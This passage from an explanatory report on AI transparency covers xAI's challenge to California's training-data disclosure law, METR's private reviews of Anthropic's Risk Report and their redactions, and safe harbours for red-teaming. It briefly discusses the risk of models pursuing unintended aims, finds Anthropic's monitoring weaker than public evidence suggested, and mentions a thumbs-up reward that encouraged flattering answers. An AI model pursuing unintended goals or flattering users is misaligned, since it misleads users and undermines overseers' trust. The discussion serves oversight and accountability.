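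Even so, xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law was a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP (2026), a privacy professionals' association, lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution. The First protects companies against some kinds of forced speech, and the Fifth stops the government from taking property without compensation.

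On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law during the case because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (quoted in Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). California replied in July that the law covers facts that help customers choose a product, which it calls "classic commercial speech" (quoted in MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). US courts generally let governments regulate commercial speech more freely than other speech. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, expected a ruling later in 2026 (CAIDP, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

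CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming other people's data as its own secret. This is only partly convincing, because a company's choice of data can be valuable even if every item is public. California's better argument is that a high-level summary needn't reveal that choice. But a summary that reveals less is also less useful to someone trying to explain a false answer. A law that required developers to disclose enough to explain false answers would give xAI a much stronger case.

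### Evaluators inside the company

Auditors can learn much more from private access than from legally required disclosures. METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has read confidential material at several companies. Two of its 2026 projects examined claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Neither project was about hallucination, but both show what an outsider can learn from a company's internal records.

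Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used the internal version of the report to assess Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company didn't intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of the company's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

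The second project looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly twice the earlier rate of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

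METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic treats as an early warning. Someone who read only the public version could easily have thought the models were well below that threshold.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic had already written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

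Over eleven weeks, METR's team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on computing, staffing and unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Published weights would have revealed none of this, because they don't contain those records and outsiders can't download unreleased models.

### What the public must take on trust

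In return for this access, METR had to let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

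The remaining evidence allows only a rough check. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its public analysis of benchmark scores gives an estimate of 1.9 times, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Readers therefore have to trust METR that the hidden evidence supports a figure near two, even though METR says much of it had more than one plausible interpretation.

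They also have to trust METR's independence. Anthropic didn't pay for the assessment, but it gave METR free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed both facts and admitted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He thinks an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public weakens his point about independence, but he is right about authority. For example, partway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and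 making models more capable.

Anthropic has since changed its terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it promised METR "employee-like access". Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over publication and limited redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may also state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are better, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

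A public body has also failed to get the evidence so far. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business and science committee, asked for the full November report. Anthropic refused on 4 December 2026, and White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, conceded on the company's behalf that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

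Byrne's request is reasonable because Anthropic's stated concern is that competitors would benefit, and a confidential copy would greatly reduce that risk. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the full report. A subpoena would have legal force, unlike METR's access.

Large redactions aren't inevitable. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Questions about how fast a company is progressing may be more commercially sensitive than questions about its safeguards.

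### Disclosure behind closed doors

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* finds that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. The non-profit reviewed what 13 organisations had published about the effects of their models. It found more information than ever on how people use AI, but could not tell from public sources how often harms and serious incidents occur. The leading organisations had made moderate progress on reporting incidents, and the rest only limited progress.

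Private disclosure to a government can be harder to assess than METR's work, since METR at least told the public what kinds of evidence were missing. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare explains in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not release details of the framework. If a government won't explain its testing, outsiders can't tell how demanding the tests were.

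Companies can also turn down voluntary testing. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute in September.

### A safe harbour for independent researchers

A company's terms of service may forbid uninvited researchers from trying to get around a model's safeguards, and the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues argue that this deters useful research. ("Red teaming" means deliberately trying to make a system fail.) They add that companies' own access programmes are a poor substitute because a company can choose researchers it expects to be friendly.

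One proposal would have AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow reasonable rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for that research. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants to keep out people who only pretend to do research. Researchers could appeal if the company closed their accounts.

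Companies have only partly adopted this. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, promise not to take legal action over good-faith security research that follows their disclosure policies. But such policies mainly cover weaknesses that attackers could exploit, so they may not protect someone who bypasses a refusal to find out whether a chatbot invents drug doses. A company that promises not to sue can also still close a researcher's account. Broader protection would place little burden on companies and wouldn't require them to reveal trade secrets, but it would only make it safer for researchers to use the interface, which is of limited use for finding causes.

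### Who can act on what they learn

| Route | Who learns what | Who can act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights and data | Anyone can test the model and search the data | Users can change their own copies | The developer stops releasing models, or releases a different version from the one it sells |
| Compulsory training summary | Everyone gets an outline of the data | Authors can sue, customers can go elsewhere, and regulators can penalise a missing summary | The developer complies with vague answers |
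| Regulator's access | Officials can read about the training and test the model | Regulators can order changes and, in the EU, impose fines | Officials lack the staff or the will, and the public can't tell |
| Private evaluator | A few researchers see internal records and talk to staff | The developer can change its conduct, and the evaluator can warn the public | The developer redacts the evidence or ends the access |

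Suppose another company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The company's EU training summary might show that it used data from conversations, but not that it rewarded the model for answers users liked. An evaluator with access to the training records could find the reward and advise the company to remove it. The AI Office could ask for the same records and, if the company had broken the Act, order it to fix the problem.

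A private evaluator with access to a closed model's training data could also use Kalai and colleagues' theorem to estimate the minimum error rate. Publishing only that percentage would reveal very little about the data to competitors, though readers would have to trust the evaluator's calculation.
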